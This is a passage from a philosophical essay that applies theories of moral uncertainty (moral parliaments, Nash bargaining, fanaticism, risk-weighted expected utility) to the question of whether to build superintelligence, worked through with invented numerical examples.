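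The verdict also depends on how finely a person divides the views, as it did for Dan. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) gives a starker case, in which someone has 9% credence in each of ten versions of utilitarianism and 10% in egoism. This person must follow egoism because it has the most credence, even when what it recommends is wrong according to all ten versions of utilitarianism.

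Choosing the option that is most likely to be permissible avoids this problem, but it still ignores how much is at stake on each view. Newberry and Ord illustrate both rules with Kira, who is ordering dinner and has four views about food:

- 40% credence that only human welfare counts, so she should have the pork pie, which she would enjoy most.
- 30% credence that pigs count and clams don't, so she should have the linguine with clams.
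- 10% credence that all animals count, so she should have the lentil curry.
- 20% credence that eating pork is forbidden, so she may have either of the other dishes.

Under her favorite view, she should choose the pie. The linguine is the dish most likely to be permissible, at 50%. But if only human welfare counts, choosing the curry means giving up just a little pleasure, while under each of the other views, choosing at least one of the dishes is seriously wrong.

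### The moral parliament

In a blog post, *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?* (2009), Bostrom proposed that a person imagine a parliament in which their moral views bargain and vote. He had developed the idea with Toby Ord, and called it a kind of metaphor that seems to get things roughly right. Newberry and Ord's preferred version works like this:

1. Each view gets delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it. In a parliament of 100, 60% credence gives a view 60 delegates.
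2. The delegates negotiate. They can trade votes on one matter for votes on another, propose new options, or agree to support a compromise.
3. Each delegate casts one vote, believing that a lottery will decide and that an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. This is called proportional chances voting.
4. The person does whatever got the most votes.

The delegates' false belief that a lottery will decide the outcome gives them a reason to compromise. If they knew that the option with the most votes would win, a bloc of 51 could ignore the other 49. In a lottery every vote changes the odds, so even a large majority has a reason to make concessions to a small minority. The person counts the votes instead of holding the lottery because a real lottery would sometimes select an option that almost nobody supported. Members of a real parliament would notice the trick, but we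 can stipulate that imaginary delegates don't.

In Kira's parliament, 60 of the 100 delegates strongly oppose the pie, ten strongly oppose the linguine, and nobody strongly opposes the curry. Newberry and Ord think the delegates would most plausibly settle on the curry. They are judging how the talks would go, because the example doesn't give enough numbers to calculate the result.

In Bostrom's example, someone with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in utilitarianism might donate part of their income to research on existential risks and otherwise live selfishly. The utilitarian delegates trade away their influence over all other issues to win on the one that matters most to them.

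If the only options are building superintelligence and relinquishment, and the delegates have nothing else to trade, they cannot bargain. Each votes for the option their view ranks higher, and the majority decides. The break-even credence is therefore 50%, as it was when variance normalization used only these two options.

### A third option

Suppose humanity could also build superintelligence later, with safeguards, which still counts as building. The safeguards cut the risk of astronomical suffering from 2% to 0.2%. Waiting lowers the chance of flourishing from 60% to 57% and raises the risk of extinction from 38% to 42.8%, perhaps because other dangerous technologies arrive in the meantime. These numbers, like the others in the example, are invented.

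| View | Build now | Build later with safeguards | Relinquish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical utilitarianism | +0.58 | 0.57 − 0.002 = +0.568 | 0 |
| Strict negative utilitarianism | −0.02 | −0.002 | 0 |
| w = 100 | −1.40 | 0.57 − 0.20 = +0.37 | 0 |

Suppose strict negative utilitarians hold a share c of the delegates and classical utilitarians hold the rest. If the talks fail, the delegates expect relinquishment with probability c and building now with probability 1 − c.

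- The lottery is worth 0.58 × (1 − c) to classical utilitarians. They prefer the delay if 0.568 is greater than this, which is true when c is above about 2%.
- The lottery is worth −0.02 × (1 − c) to strict negative utilitarians. They prefer the delay if −0.002 is greater than this, which is true when c is below 90%.

So if c is between about 2% and 90%, both sides do better by all voting for the delay. The range is wide because each side gives up little and gains a lot. For the classical utilitarians, waiting is worth 0.012 less than building now but 0.568 more than relinquishment. The strict negative utilitarians accept a 0.2% risk to avoid a 2% one.

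The deal has to be binding, because once everyone has agreed to wait, a classical utilitarian delegate could slightly improve the lottery by their own standards by secretly voting to build now, and a strict negative utilitarian could do the same by secretly voting to relinquish. Since the delegates are imaginary, we can stipulate that they keep their promises.

Ordinary averaging gives a view held with low credence less influence than the parliament does. If both views give suffering the same disvalue, the delay has the highest average only when c, the credence in strict negative utilitarianism, is between 40% and about 99.6%. At 5%, a person who averages would build now, while a person who follows the parliament would wait for the safeguards.

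In this example, delay is the best option on any view with a suffering weight between about 1.7 and 285, so a view with w = 100 supports it without any bargaining. Delay is also better than relinquishing under classical utilitarianism, so someone torn between that view and w = 100 shouldn't relinquish, however they divide their credence between the two. The earlier thresholds of 29%, 50% and 98% no longer matter, because they came from comparing relinquishment only with building now.

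Their parliament may still choose to build at once. Suppose 60 delegates are classical utilitarians and 40 have w = 100. If the talks fail, the 40 will vote for the delay, so the classical utilitarians expect a 60% chance of building now, their first choice, and a 40% chance of the delay, a close second. That is worth 0.6 × 0.58 + 0.4 × 0.568 = 0.575 to them, slightly more than the 0.568 they would get from a certain delay, so they refuse the deal and win the vote. They would have agreed to wait if the 40 were strict negative utilitarians, who would otherwise vote to relinquish. The minority thus does better by holding the less moderate view, even though waiting instead of building now would lose the classical utilitarians 0.012 and gain the delegates with w = 100 1.77, each measured on their own scale.

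Holders of the common-sense view with a ceiling and a floor on value rate the delay at 0.568, below both building now (0.58) and relinquishment (0.80), because extinction is their main worry and waiting makes it more likely. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) describes a deal that might suit them better, in which people with common-sense values get the Milky Way and total utilitarians get every other reachable galaxy. Both groups could get nearly everything they want. But humanity would have to survive building superintelligence first, so in the example the common-sense delegates would still object to the 38% risk of extinction.

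### If there is no good compromise

A compromise can be much worse than this delay and still be acceptable to both groups. With equal numbers of classical and strict negative utilitarians, the lottery is worth 0.29 to the first group and −0.01 to the second. Building later with a 30% chance of flourishing and a 0.5% risk of astronomical suffering would be worth 0.295 and −0.005, so both groups would prefer it to the lottery.

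Even so, there may be no option that both groups prefer to the lottery. Nobody knows how to show that a safeguard works against astronomical suffering, and Sotala and Gloor's near-miss scenarios suggest that partly successful alignment could make such suffering more likely. A halt might also collapse before the safeguards were ready. If there is no such option, the majority decides, and 49 strict negative utilitarians out of 100 have no effect on the outcome.

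They could try to trade their votes for concessions elsewhere, but anything that happens only on Earth is worth about zero on the scale of the example, so the concession would have to be astronomical too. Classical utilitarians might promise that a flourishing civilization would devote many of its resources to relieving suffering, which amounts to proposing a different third option.

Private donors have more room to trade. Rethink Priorities describes two views that favor donating to opposite sides of the gun control debate. Since the donations would cancel out, giving all the money to Oxfam is better according to both views, even if Oxfam doesn't rank very high on either. Similarly, a donor who is torn over superintelligence could fund research on safeguards instead of giving half the money to developers and half to campaigners for a ban.

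### Nash bargaining

A parliament leaves the result of the talks to the imagination. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, replace the talks with a formula from economics, the Nash bargaining solution. It starts from a fallback, which is what the parties get if they fail to agree. For each option, we calculate how much better it is than the fallback on each view, raise that gain to the power of the person's credence in the view, and multiply the results:

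(gain on view 1)^C₁ × (gain on view 2)^C₂ × …

The person rules out any option that some view ranks below the fallback, then chooses the remaining option with the highest product. Lotteries between options also count as options. If we multiply all of a view's values by 100, every product grows by the same factor and the choice stays the same, so the method needs no exchange rate between views.

Suppose a person divides their credence equally between classical and strict negative utilitarianism, and the fallback gives each view the value of its worst option. The worst option for classical utilitarianism is relinquishment, with a value of 0, and the worst for strict negative utilitarianism is building now, with a value of −0.02.

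- The delay improves on the fallback by 0.568 and 0.018, so its product is √(0.568 × 0.018) = 0.101.
- A coin flip between building now and relinquishing improves on it by 0.29 and 0.01, so its product is √(0.29 × 0.01) = 0.054.
- Building now and relinquishing each score zero, because one view gains nothing.

With this fallback, the delay wins outright whenever the credence in strict negative utilitarianism is between about 2% and 90%, the same range as in the parliament. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find a similar pattern in an abstract case where each of two views assigns 1 to its preferred option, 0 to the other view's preferred option, and 0.7 to a compromise. The compromise wins when each view has between 30% and 70% of the credence.

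They also note that the method behaves much like variance normalization, which rescales each view by its spread before averaging. The match is very close in the running example, where variance normalization over the same three options, weighted equally, recommends the delay from 2.2% to 90.4%.

With only two options and the same fallback, the Nash solution is a lottery weighted by credence. A person with 60% credence in classical utilitarianism and 40% in strict negative utilitarianism would build with a probability of 60% and relinquish with a probability of 40%. It is hard to believe that anyone should decide this way, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see the weakness as a general one. Many people who are unsure whether to give to the poor or to animals would like to split their donation. If the good done is proportional to the money, splitting is optimal under the Nash formula, but a suitably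 weighted coin flip for the whole sum scores just as highly, and few people who want to split would be equally happy with the coin flip.

Newberry and Ord regard the parliament's search for compromise as a strength. When two options are each excellent on one view and barely tolerable on the other, they think a middling option would be more appropriate than either. Averaging often can't recommend the middling option, because a large enough gain on one view can always make up for a loss on the other. But as the coin flip shows, the Nash formula favors options with a decent expected value on every view, and these can still turn out badly on one of them. In 2019 Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one form of averaging, but they call the question open in the version they published in 2024.

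### Choosing the fallback

When a company and a union bargain, there is a fact about what will happen if the talks fail. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that there is no obvious equivalent for bargaining between one person's moral views. The candidates they consider include each view's worst option, a lottery weighted by credence, and a fixed point such as doing nothing.

The choice can determine the result. The table uses the same three options and two views, with c as the credence in strict negative utilitarianism. Its last row assumes that if nobody agrees, the outcome is the reckless developer's offer, which has a 50% chance of flourishing and a 20% risk of astronomical suffering.

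| Fallback | Value to classical utilitarians | Value to strict negative utilitarians | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building now | 0.58 | −0.02 | Building now, at any c below 100% |
| Relinquishment | 0 | 0 | Relinquishment, at any c above 0% |
| Lottery weighted by credence | 0.58 × (1 − c) | −0.02 × (1 − c) | The delay for certain, if c is between 13% and 72% |
| Each view's worst option | 0 | −0.02 | The delay for certain, if c is between 2% and 90% |
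| Reckless building | 0.30 | −0.20 | The delay for certain, if c is between 33% and 99.5% |

If the fallback is building now, classical utilitarians already have their favorite option, so they block every alternative, even if the person is 99% sure of strict negative utilitarianism. If the fallback is relinquishment, strict negative utilitarians block every alternative for the same reason.

In the other rows, credences outside the stated range usually lead to a lottery between the delay and one of the other options. With the credence-weighted fallback, for example, a c of 5% gives an 83% chance of building now and a 17% chance of the delay. If the person has to choose a single option, the range for that fallback widens to 2–90%, because neither building now nor relinquishing is better than the fallback lottery on both views.

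Reckless building is bad on both views, so supporters of each have reason to agree on something else. But strict negative utilitarians have more to fear from it, which weakens their bargaining position. When c is 25%, the result is to build now.

"Doing nothing" is ambiguous here. No superintelligence exists yet, which suggests relinquishment as the fallback. But relinquishment requires governments to enforce a ban forever, and if nobody agrees to one, somebody will probably build superintelligence. A person could defend either relinquishment or building as the natural fallback, and the choice could reverse the verdict.

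### A parliament with negative utilitarians

Rethink Priorities, a research organization, has built a Moral Parliament Tool that includes suffering-focused delegates. The tool applies several methods to the same set of views, but it divides a charitable budget among projects and doesn't address whether to build superintelligence.

In one test the team modeled the effective altruism community, whose members try to do the most good they can with their money and careers. In a 2019 survey, 67% of respondents identified most with utilitarianism, and a quarter of those leaned toward negative utilitarianism. The team therefore made two thirds of the delegates utilitarians, with negative utilitarians making up about a sixth of the whole parliament. The remaining third held views further from standard utilitarianism, and included a large egalitarian group meant to represent people who focus on animals.

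Each view's rating of a project depends on whom the project helps, whether they are alive yet, whether it prevents harm or creates something good, what kind of value it produces, and how risky it is. The delegates considered nine invented projects, three each in global health, animal welfare and global catastrophe prevention.

| Method | Where the money went |
|---|---|
| Favorite view | Mostly preventing catastrophes |
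| Expected choiceworthiness | Shrimp welfare and AI |
| Ranked-choice voting | Shrimp welfare |
| Approval voting | Many projects, with surprisingly little for global health |
| Nash bargaining | The widest spread of projects |

Rethink Priorities concludes that no single allocation is clearly best and that the choice of method matters a lot. The team set the numbers for views and projects by discussion and found it hard to agree on them. By default, the tool assumes that each extra dollar given to a project does less good than the one before, which encourages spreading the money. But the team reports the same general pattern without that assumption.

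The wide spread under Nash bargaining comes partly from the tool's fallback. If there is no agreement, the tool spends each view's share of the budget as that view recommends, and the team found that better deals were rarely available. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, explores a similar arrangement in which a person divides their resources among moral theories in proportion to their credence in each. This suits decisions about money and time, but not a decision that one body makes for everyone, such as whether to build superintelligence, because that choice can't be divided into shares.

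In one experiment, the team found that raising the assumed size of an arts charity's benefits could make it the top choice of almost every view, but not of the negative utilitarians. They likewise would not be persuaded by an argument that a flourishing future would be even larger than people thought.

### How to list the options

Adding the delay changed the verdict, which is reasonable, since both sides preferred it to the lottery. But as with narrow variance normalization, adding an option that nobody wants can also change the verdict. Suppose the fallback is each view's worst option, and strict negative utilitarianism has 10% credence. With the original three options, the Nash solution is the delay. If the reckless developer's offer is added, the value of strict negative utilitarianism's worst option falls from −0.02 to −0.20, and the solution becomes building now, even though both views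 rank the reckless offer below building now. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest defining the fallback using only options for which no alternative is better on one view without being worse on another. This excludes the reckless offer, so adding it would make no difference.

The outcome also depends on whether a person makes several decisions together or one at a time. In another of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, someone evenly divided between total utilitarianism and common-sense morality must kill one person or let two die, and must also give money either to reduce extinction risk or to help homeless people. Utilitarians care much more about where the money goes, and common-sense moralists care much more about not killing. If the person applies the Nash solution to each choice separately, with each view's worst option as the fallback, they flip a coin both times. If they consider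 both choices together, they let two die and give to reduce extinction risk, which scores 9 on each view, on a scale from −10 to 10.

Considering more decisions together leaves more room for trades like this. At the limit, a single session of parliament would cover a person's whole life, but Newberry and Ord admit that this would be too complicated to give practical guidance. Separate sessions are manageable, but they can produce a series of decisions that is worse on every view than some other series, and can lead to the same circular preferences as narrow variance normalization. Newberry and Ord recommend using common sense to decide when to convene the parliament, and reserving it for choices with serious moral stakes and fairly clear options. A decision about superintelligence qualifies, but we can't tell from common sense whether to combine it with decisions about safety research or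 the treatment of digital minds.

### How to divide the views

Newberry and Ord argue that a parliament avoids the problem of dividing views, because 90 utilitarian delegates have the same number of votes whether they form one party or ten. Splitting a view into identical copies doesn't change the result of the Nash formula either, because a gain to the power 0.2 times the same gain to the power 0.1 equals that gain to the power 0.3.

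Both points assume that the versions agree about the options. Suppose 40 classical utilitarians, 25 delegates with w = 100 and 35 strict negative utilitarians vote in a parliament without bargaining. The delegates with w = 100 rank the delay first, relinquishment second and building now last.

- If the most first choices win, humanity builds now, with 40 votes to 35 for relinquishment and 25 for the delay.
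- In ranked-choice voting, the delay has the fewest first choices and drops out. Its 25 votes pass to relinquishment, which wins by 60 to 40.
- In head-to-head votes, the delay beats building now by 60 to 40 and relinquishment by 65 to 35.

The same 100 delegates thus produce all three verdicts. Grouping the 60 suffering-focused delegates into one party would not resolve this, because somebody would have to decide whether the party supports relinquishment or the delay. Bargaining helps more, because if the three groups expect a lottery based on their first choices, they all prefer the delay to that lottery and can agree on it under Newberry and Ord's rules.

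### Threats between delegates

Delegates who are allowed to make deals might also make threats. In a parliament with equal numbers of classical and strict negative utilitarians, the classical utilitarians could threaten to vote for the reckless developer's offer unless everyone agrees to build now. Carrying out the threat would cut the lottery's value for them from 0.29 to 0.15. But it would make the lottery worth −0.10 to the strict negative utilitarians, who would give in because building now is worth −0.02 to them. The strict negative utilitarians have no comparable threat, because they were already going to vote for relinquishment, the classical utilitarians' worst option.

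A person can rule this out by requiring every delegate to vote for their own view's first choice if the talks fail. The earlier calculations assumed this rule. The rule also stops the delegates with w = 100 from threatening to vote for relinquishment, which was their only way to push a classical utilitarian majority into accepting the delay.

Real groups can't rule out threats just by assuming there are none. In an example from Forethought's essay on bargaining between people with different values, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so she threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless he hands over resources. On views that weigh bad things heavily, carrying out even a few such threats could destroy most of the value of the future. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, and could lose most of their resources to those who do. If governments with different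 values negotiated over superintelligence, a government's concern about suffering could therefore be a weakness, because the others would know what to threaten.

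## Checking whether tiny credences or probabilities decide the result

Fanaticism means letting a tiny credence or probability settle a decision because the stakes are enormous or infinite. A view with 1% of the delegates in a moral parliament can seldom decide the result, but a view with 1% credence easily can under expected choiceworthiness if it gives one option an extreme enough value. Neither method prevents fanaticism when the tiny number is the probability of an outcome, because all the delegates may then fear the same unlikely outcome.

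### A tiny credence in an extreme view

Take a person torn between classical utilitarianism and a view with a higher suffering weight, w, and suppose that both views give happiness the same value. Averaging gave a break-even credence, c*, of 29% for w = 100 and 2.9% for w = 1,000. For any weight above 30, the same calculation gives

c* = 29 / (w − 1).

The threshold credence c* is 0.0029% when the weight w is a million, and it approaches zero as w grows. For a lexical view, any credence above zero is enough. Someone who was 99.99% sure of classical utilitarianism would still have to forgo superintelligence, even if building it carried only a one-in-a-billion risk of astronomical suffering.

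If the views agree about suffering instead of happiness, the extreme view still has very little influence, however high its weight.

### A tiny probability of vast suffering

A remote possibility can also decide the result for someone who has no moral doubts. Suppose a convinced classical utilitarian adds to the example a one-in-a-million chance of a future with 100 million times as much suffering as the flourishing future has happiness. Expected suffering rises by 100, so building is worth 0.60 − 0.02 − 100 = −99.42, and the classical utilitarian relinquishes. The break-even weight, w*, falls from 30 to 0.006. Even a one-in-170-million chance of the new outcome would reverse the decision.

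A single scenario accounts for nearly all of the expected suffering here. Fat-tailed suffering had a milder effect earlier, when a scenario with a probability of about 1 in 6,000 halved w*.

A tiny chance of vast happiness can dominate the result in the same way. If there is also a one-in-a-million chance of a future 100 million times as happy as the flourishing one, the two extremes cancel for a classical utilitarian, and building is again worth +0.58. If the happy extreme is twice as likely as the miserable one, building is worth +100.58. The verdict then depends on which of two remote possibilities is more likely, and nobody has evidence about that.

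The extremes cancel only for classical utilitarians, who weigh happiness and suffering equally. With both extremes included, expected happiness is 100.60 and expected suffering is 100.02, so w* is about 1.006. Someone who gives suffering 10 times as much weight as happiness would value building at +0.40 without the extremes and −899.6 with them. Including balanced extremes therefore makes relinquishment the better choice for anyone who gives suffering noticeably more weight than happiness.

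Infinite stakes are worse because they can leave an option with no average value. MacAskill and colleagues point out that we should give some credence to an infinitely good heaven that only churchgoers can enter, and to science one day producing infinitely good outcomes. If an option has some chance of an infinitely good outcome and some chance of an infinitely bad one, its expected value is undefined. They think this is true of every option a real person faces, in which case we could never choose between options by averaging.

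### Accepting the result or ruling it out

Their main example concerns Doug, who could save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms somebody. He is 99% sure of utilitarianism, on which the lives are worth 10 and the lie costs 0.01, so lying is worth 9.99. He gives the other 1% to an absolutist view on which saving lives is good but nobody may ever lie. If lying is infinitely wrong on that view, the average value of lying is minus infinity, and Doug must let ten people die because of a view he gives only a 1% chance of being true.

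The philosopher Jacob Ross suggested accepting this conclusion, however strange it seems. MacAskill and colleagues object that accepting it doesn't produce a decision, because Doug should also have some credence in a view on which failing to save the ten people is absolutely wrong. Refusing to lie then has an average of minus infinity too. Similarly, someone who takes a lexical view of suffering seriously should give some credence to an absolute duty to rescue the people now alive from aging and disease, and on that view relinquishment would be infinitely wrong. They could choose the option less likely to be infinitely wrong, but then the choice might depend on whether one credence is 0.3% and the other 0.2%.

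Ross also suggested that a reasonable person would give such views no credence, or an infinitesimal one, meaning a credence above zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. MacAskill and colleagues reply that no evidence could ever change a credence of zero, yet we can easily imagine evidence that should. All our intellectual peers might come to accept absolutism after long reflection, or God might announce that it is true. An infinitesimal credence departs from standard probability theory, and still seems overconfident when Kant and Anscombe, on some readings, held absolutist views.

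Giving no credence to lexical views about suffering would be just as hard to justify. In *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics*, Vinding questions the idea that pleasure can "outweigh" suffering at all. He argues that people who rely on this idea rarely explain in what sense one person's pleasure makes up for another's pain, or why it should. Someone can think this challenge has an answer without being certain that it does.

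### Rankings and split scalings

MacAskill and colleagues regard fanaticism mainly as a problem about probability. It arises even for people with no moral uncertainty. MacAskill and colleagues don't think anyone has found the best solution for that case, but they expect it to work for moral uncertainty too. They also make two proposals that apply only to moral views.

One approach would treat absolutist views as rankings, in which lying is worse than not lying but how much worse is undefined. We would then combine the rankings by the Borda rule. An option gets one point for every option it beats in a ranking, weighted by our credence in that view. With two options, the one with more credence behind it wins, so Doug lies.

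For building and relinquishment, this gives a c* of 50% for a lexical view, if we also use only a ranking for classical utilitarianism. Adding the reckless developer's offer, which carries a 20% risk of astronomical suffering, raises c* to 67%, although nobody would accept the offer. Classical utilitarians rank it between building and relinquishment, while holders of a lexical view rank it last. Building then gets 2 points from classical utilitarianism and 1 from the lexical view, while relinquishment gets 0 and 2. A ranking also discards information. That may suit an absolute ban on lying, but on a lexical view about suffering, a 20% risk can be ten times as bad as a 2% risk.

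Their other proposal keeps the infinite wrong but splits credence between two scalings of utilitarianism. They write each value as an ordered pair, as we did for lexical views. One version of utilitarianism agrees with absolutism about the value of saving lives. The other agrees about how wrong lying is, so the lie counts as −1 in the first entry. Since saving the ten lives is 1,000 times as good as the lie is bad, lying to save them scores 1,000 − 1 = 999 in that entry.

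| Option | Utilitarianism, matched on lives | Utilitarianism, matched on lying | Absolutism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | (0, 9.99) | (999, 0) | (−1, 10) |
| Don't lie | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

If Doug has 1% credence in absolutism and a credence of q in the version matched on lying, the first entry for lying averages 999q − 0.01. This is positive when q is above about 0.001%, so he lies if he gives that version more than one 999th as much credence as absolutism. MacAskill and colleagues give one 99th, which would be correct if the loss from lying were 0.1 instead of the 0.01 they state.

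The same method works for superintelligence. On a lexical view, building it has the value (−0.02, 0.60). On classical utilitarianism, the value is (0, 0.58) if the two views agree about happiness and (0.58, 0) if they agree about suffering. The person builds if their credence in the version matched on suffering is more than 0.02 / 0.58, or 1/29, of their credence in the lexical view. If their credence in the lexical view is 1%, a credence of 0.035% in that version is enough.

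This preserves the intuitive verdict, but only by making it depend on another tiny credence. It can also produce fanaticism in the opposite direction. Someone 90% sure of the lexical view would have to build if they gave 3.2% credence to the version of classical utilitarianism matched on suffering. MacAskill and colleagues find matching on lives more natural in Doug's case, but they aren't certain of it, and on their proposal that slight doubt is enough to change what he should do.

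### Bounding value

Most people who try to stop tiny probabilities from deciding the result limit how good or bad an outcome can be. Suppose no future can be worse than -1,000 times the value of the flourishing future. A one-in-a-million chance of the worst future then lowers the expected value of building by only 0.001, to 0.579, and the classical utilitarian builds.

Mogensen explains that if a gamble can have infinitely many outcomes, natural extensions of the standard axioms of orthodox decision theory require a limit on value. For example, a game might pay 2 units of value with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite, and a person with no limit on value would prefer the game to every prize it could pay. Many philosophers still find it incredible that rationality requires a limit.

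A limit works only if it keeps the worst future less than 580,000 times as bad as the flourishing future is good. Otherwise, the one-in-a-million chance again decides the matter. The person also has to be very sure that there is a limit. Suppose they have 99% credence in the limit of 1,000 and 1% in unlimited value, and give the flourishing future the same value under both views. The average is 0.99 × 0.579 − 0.01 × 99.42 = −0.42, so they still relinquish.

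The limit also distorts choices near it. If the best possible future is worth 1,000 and someone is guaranteed a future worth 999, they would refuse a 0.2% risk of losing it for any improvement, however large. MacAskill and colleagues add that the value of a choice can depend oddly on the past, because past events help determine how close the world is to the limit.

Beliefs about distant planets can also affect the result. Mogensen considers an S-shaped curve centred on the value of a world containing nothing good or bad. A person avoids risk above that point and seeks it below. If they believe that the universe is full of miserable aliens, they are far down the curve and may gamble on human survival for that reason alone.

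### Ignoring small probabilities

A blunter solution is to ignore any outcome whose probability is below some cut-off, such as one in 100,000. The classical utilitarian then leaves out the one-in-a-million future and chooses to build, with an expected value of about +0.58.

The cut-off is hard to choose. If the probability of vast suffering is just below one in 100,000, the suffering is ignored, but if it is just above, the suffering reduces the value of building by 1,000. A trivial change in the evidence could therefore have an enormous effect on the decision.

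The result also depends on how finely we describe the outcomes. The example's 2% risk of astronomical suffering could consist of 2,500 scenarios, each with a different cause and a probability of 0.0008%. All of them are below the cut-off, so a person who listed them separately would ignore the whole 2%. They could group similar scenarios first, but then they would need a rule for which scenarios count as similar. The same problem arises if they ignore moral views with tiny credences, since a view with 10% credence might have hundreds of versions.

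### Why every answer has a cost

Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2021), show why it is hard to find a rule without consequences like these. In their story, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that has a 99.9% chance of giving ten years. That seems a good trade. He keeps offering new tickets, each for ten times as many years at 99.9% of the previous chance. After 50,000 trades, the person holds a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and almost certainly dies that night.

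If we accept that each trade is an improvement and that a chain of improvements must end in something better, then the last ticket is better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas call this recklessness. We can avoid it by refusing one of the trades, but then we give up an enormous gain to avoid a tiny extra risk, which they call timidity. The only other way out is to deny that a chain of improvements must end in something better. Putting a limit on value leads to timidity, while using ordinary expected value with no limit leads to recklessness.

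A similar chain of comparisons can be built from bad outcomes. A year of torment for certain seems less bad than a 99.9% chance of ten years, which seems less bad than a slightly smaller chance of a hundred. At the end of the chain, a person chooses the certain year over a negligible chance of longer torment. Someone who forgoes superintelligence because of a future with a one-in-a-million chance of happening is making the same kind of choice, and cannot reject that choice without also rejecting one of the comparisons that led to it.

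Hayden Wilkinson argues in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) that we should accept recklessness because the alternatives are worse. People who reject it must give up either a weak principle about trading probability against value or the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Their choices may also depend on beliefs about distant events that they cannot affect. In some cases, they must even make a judgement that they know they would abandon if they learned more about those events, whatever they learned.

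That is a strong case against treating the rejection of fanaticism as common sense. But Wilkinson's conclusion doesn't help anyone estimate the tiny probabilities that are supposed to guide them, and the opposed extremes show how much depends on those estimates. It also doesn't supply an expected value when the possibility of both infinite good and infinite bad leaves it undefined.

### Giving the worse outcomes more weight

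Another departure from ordinary averaging allows for caution. Pettigrew illustrates it with Sheila, a birdwatcher who gets the same pleasure from every new species. At one reserve she is sure to see 49 new species. At another she has a 50% chance of seeing 100 and a 50% chance of seeing none. The gamble has the higher average, 50 species to 49, but choosing the certain 49 seems reasonable. Sheila's caution can't come from valuing each extra species less, because she values them all equally.

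The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility permits this. To value an option, we order its outcomes from worst to best and start with the value of the worst. For each better outcome, we add the increase in value over the one before it, multiplied by r(p). Here p is the probability of doing at least that well, and the function r represents the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the result is the ordinary average. If r(p) = p², the person avoids risk, and Sheila's gamble is worth 0 + 0.5² × 100 = 25 birds.

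For building superintelligence, the worst outcome is −w. The step from there to extinction is worth w, with a 98% chance of doing at least that well. The step from extinction to flourishing is worth 1, with a 60% chance. With r(p) = p², building is worth

−w + 0.98² × w + 0.60² × 1 = 0.36 − 0.0396w.

A classical utilitarian would still build superintelligence, with an expected value of about +0.32. But w* falls from 30 to about 9, because caution reduces the weight on flourishing and nearly doubles the weight on astronomical suffering. The table describes each attitude by the number of birds that, if guaranteed, would be as good as a 50% chance of 100 birds.

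| Attitude to risk | Certain birds | w* |
|---|---|---|
| r(p) = p (neutral) | 50 | 30 |
| r(p) = p^1.5 | 35 | about 16 |
| r(p) = p² | 25 | about 9 |
| r(p) = p^2.58 | 17 | about 5 |

The last row is close to the most cautious attitude Buchak considers reasonable, under which the worse half of the outcomes matters five times as much as the better half.

Caution removes only part of the problem of tiny probabilities. With r(p) = p², a one-in-a-million chance of happiness 100 million times that of the flourishing future adds 0.0001 instead of 100. But the same chance of equally vast suffering subtracts about 200, twice as much as without caution. Tiny chances of vast suffering may therefore still determine a cautious person's decision.

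### Pettigrew's argument about extinction

Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, uses this theory to reach an alarming conclusion. He considers people who want to secure a long future for humanity because of the happiness it might contain, and gives them four possible futures to consider. One unit of value is a year of extraordinarily happy human life.

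| Future | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long and mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10^11 | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million |

A donor can give to a fund that lowers the probability of extinction by one in 100,000, or to a foundation that peacefully raises it by the same amount. The other probabilities change in proportion. By ordinary expected value, preventing extinction is worth about a billion happy years, while saving a hundred young children from a fatal disease adds about 7,000 years of life. But if r(p) = p^k and k is above 1.5, the ranking reverses, and the donor should give to the foundation.

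The reversal comes from the weights that caution gives the two extreme futures. The happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, but with k = 1.5 it gets a weight of about 3 in 100 million, while the miserable future gets about 15 in 100 million. The happy future is as good as the miserable one is bad, so the miserable one outweighs it.

Pettigrew doesn't say whether we should accept the conclusion or reject one of the premises. He compares extinction with survival, and relinquishment would keep humanity alive. If relinquishment ruled out both extreme futures and left the mediocre one, the same weights would favor it over taking a chance on the extremes, without any extra weight on suffering.

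In an earlier draft, *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* (2022), Pettigrew considers several replies. One is that a happy future would also contain great art and science, while the miserable future would contain no equal and opposite evil, so the best outcome should be better than the worst is bad. He agrees that a large enough difference would change the result, but thinks this reply looks designed to save an intuition. Another reply is that humanity's existence is valuable in itself. He answers that we value humanity for what people can do, such as love one another and make discoveries, and people in the miserable future never fulfil that potential.

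The theory itself might also be wrong. Suppose Sheila takes two trips, and on each she can either see 49 birds for certain or take a gamble that yields 100 or none. One gamble yields 100 exactly when the other yields none. If she takes the safe option both times, she sees 98 birds, but taking both gambles would have guaranteed 100. Pettigrew replies that if she knows about both trips in advance, she will see that the gambles offset each other and choose them. If she doesn't know, he finds the result untroubling, because someone who uses ordinary averaging can also end up with a losing pair of bets when their beliefs change between them.

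Mogensen objects to the comparison with extinction, which the model treats as nearly free of risk. Animals would go on living after humans died out, and an AI that replaced humanity might do far worse things than humans would. Uncertainty about how much happiness and suffering exists elsewhere also matters for risk-weighted choice, though it would make no difference to ordinary averaging.

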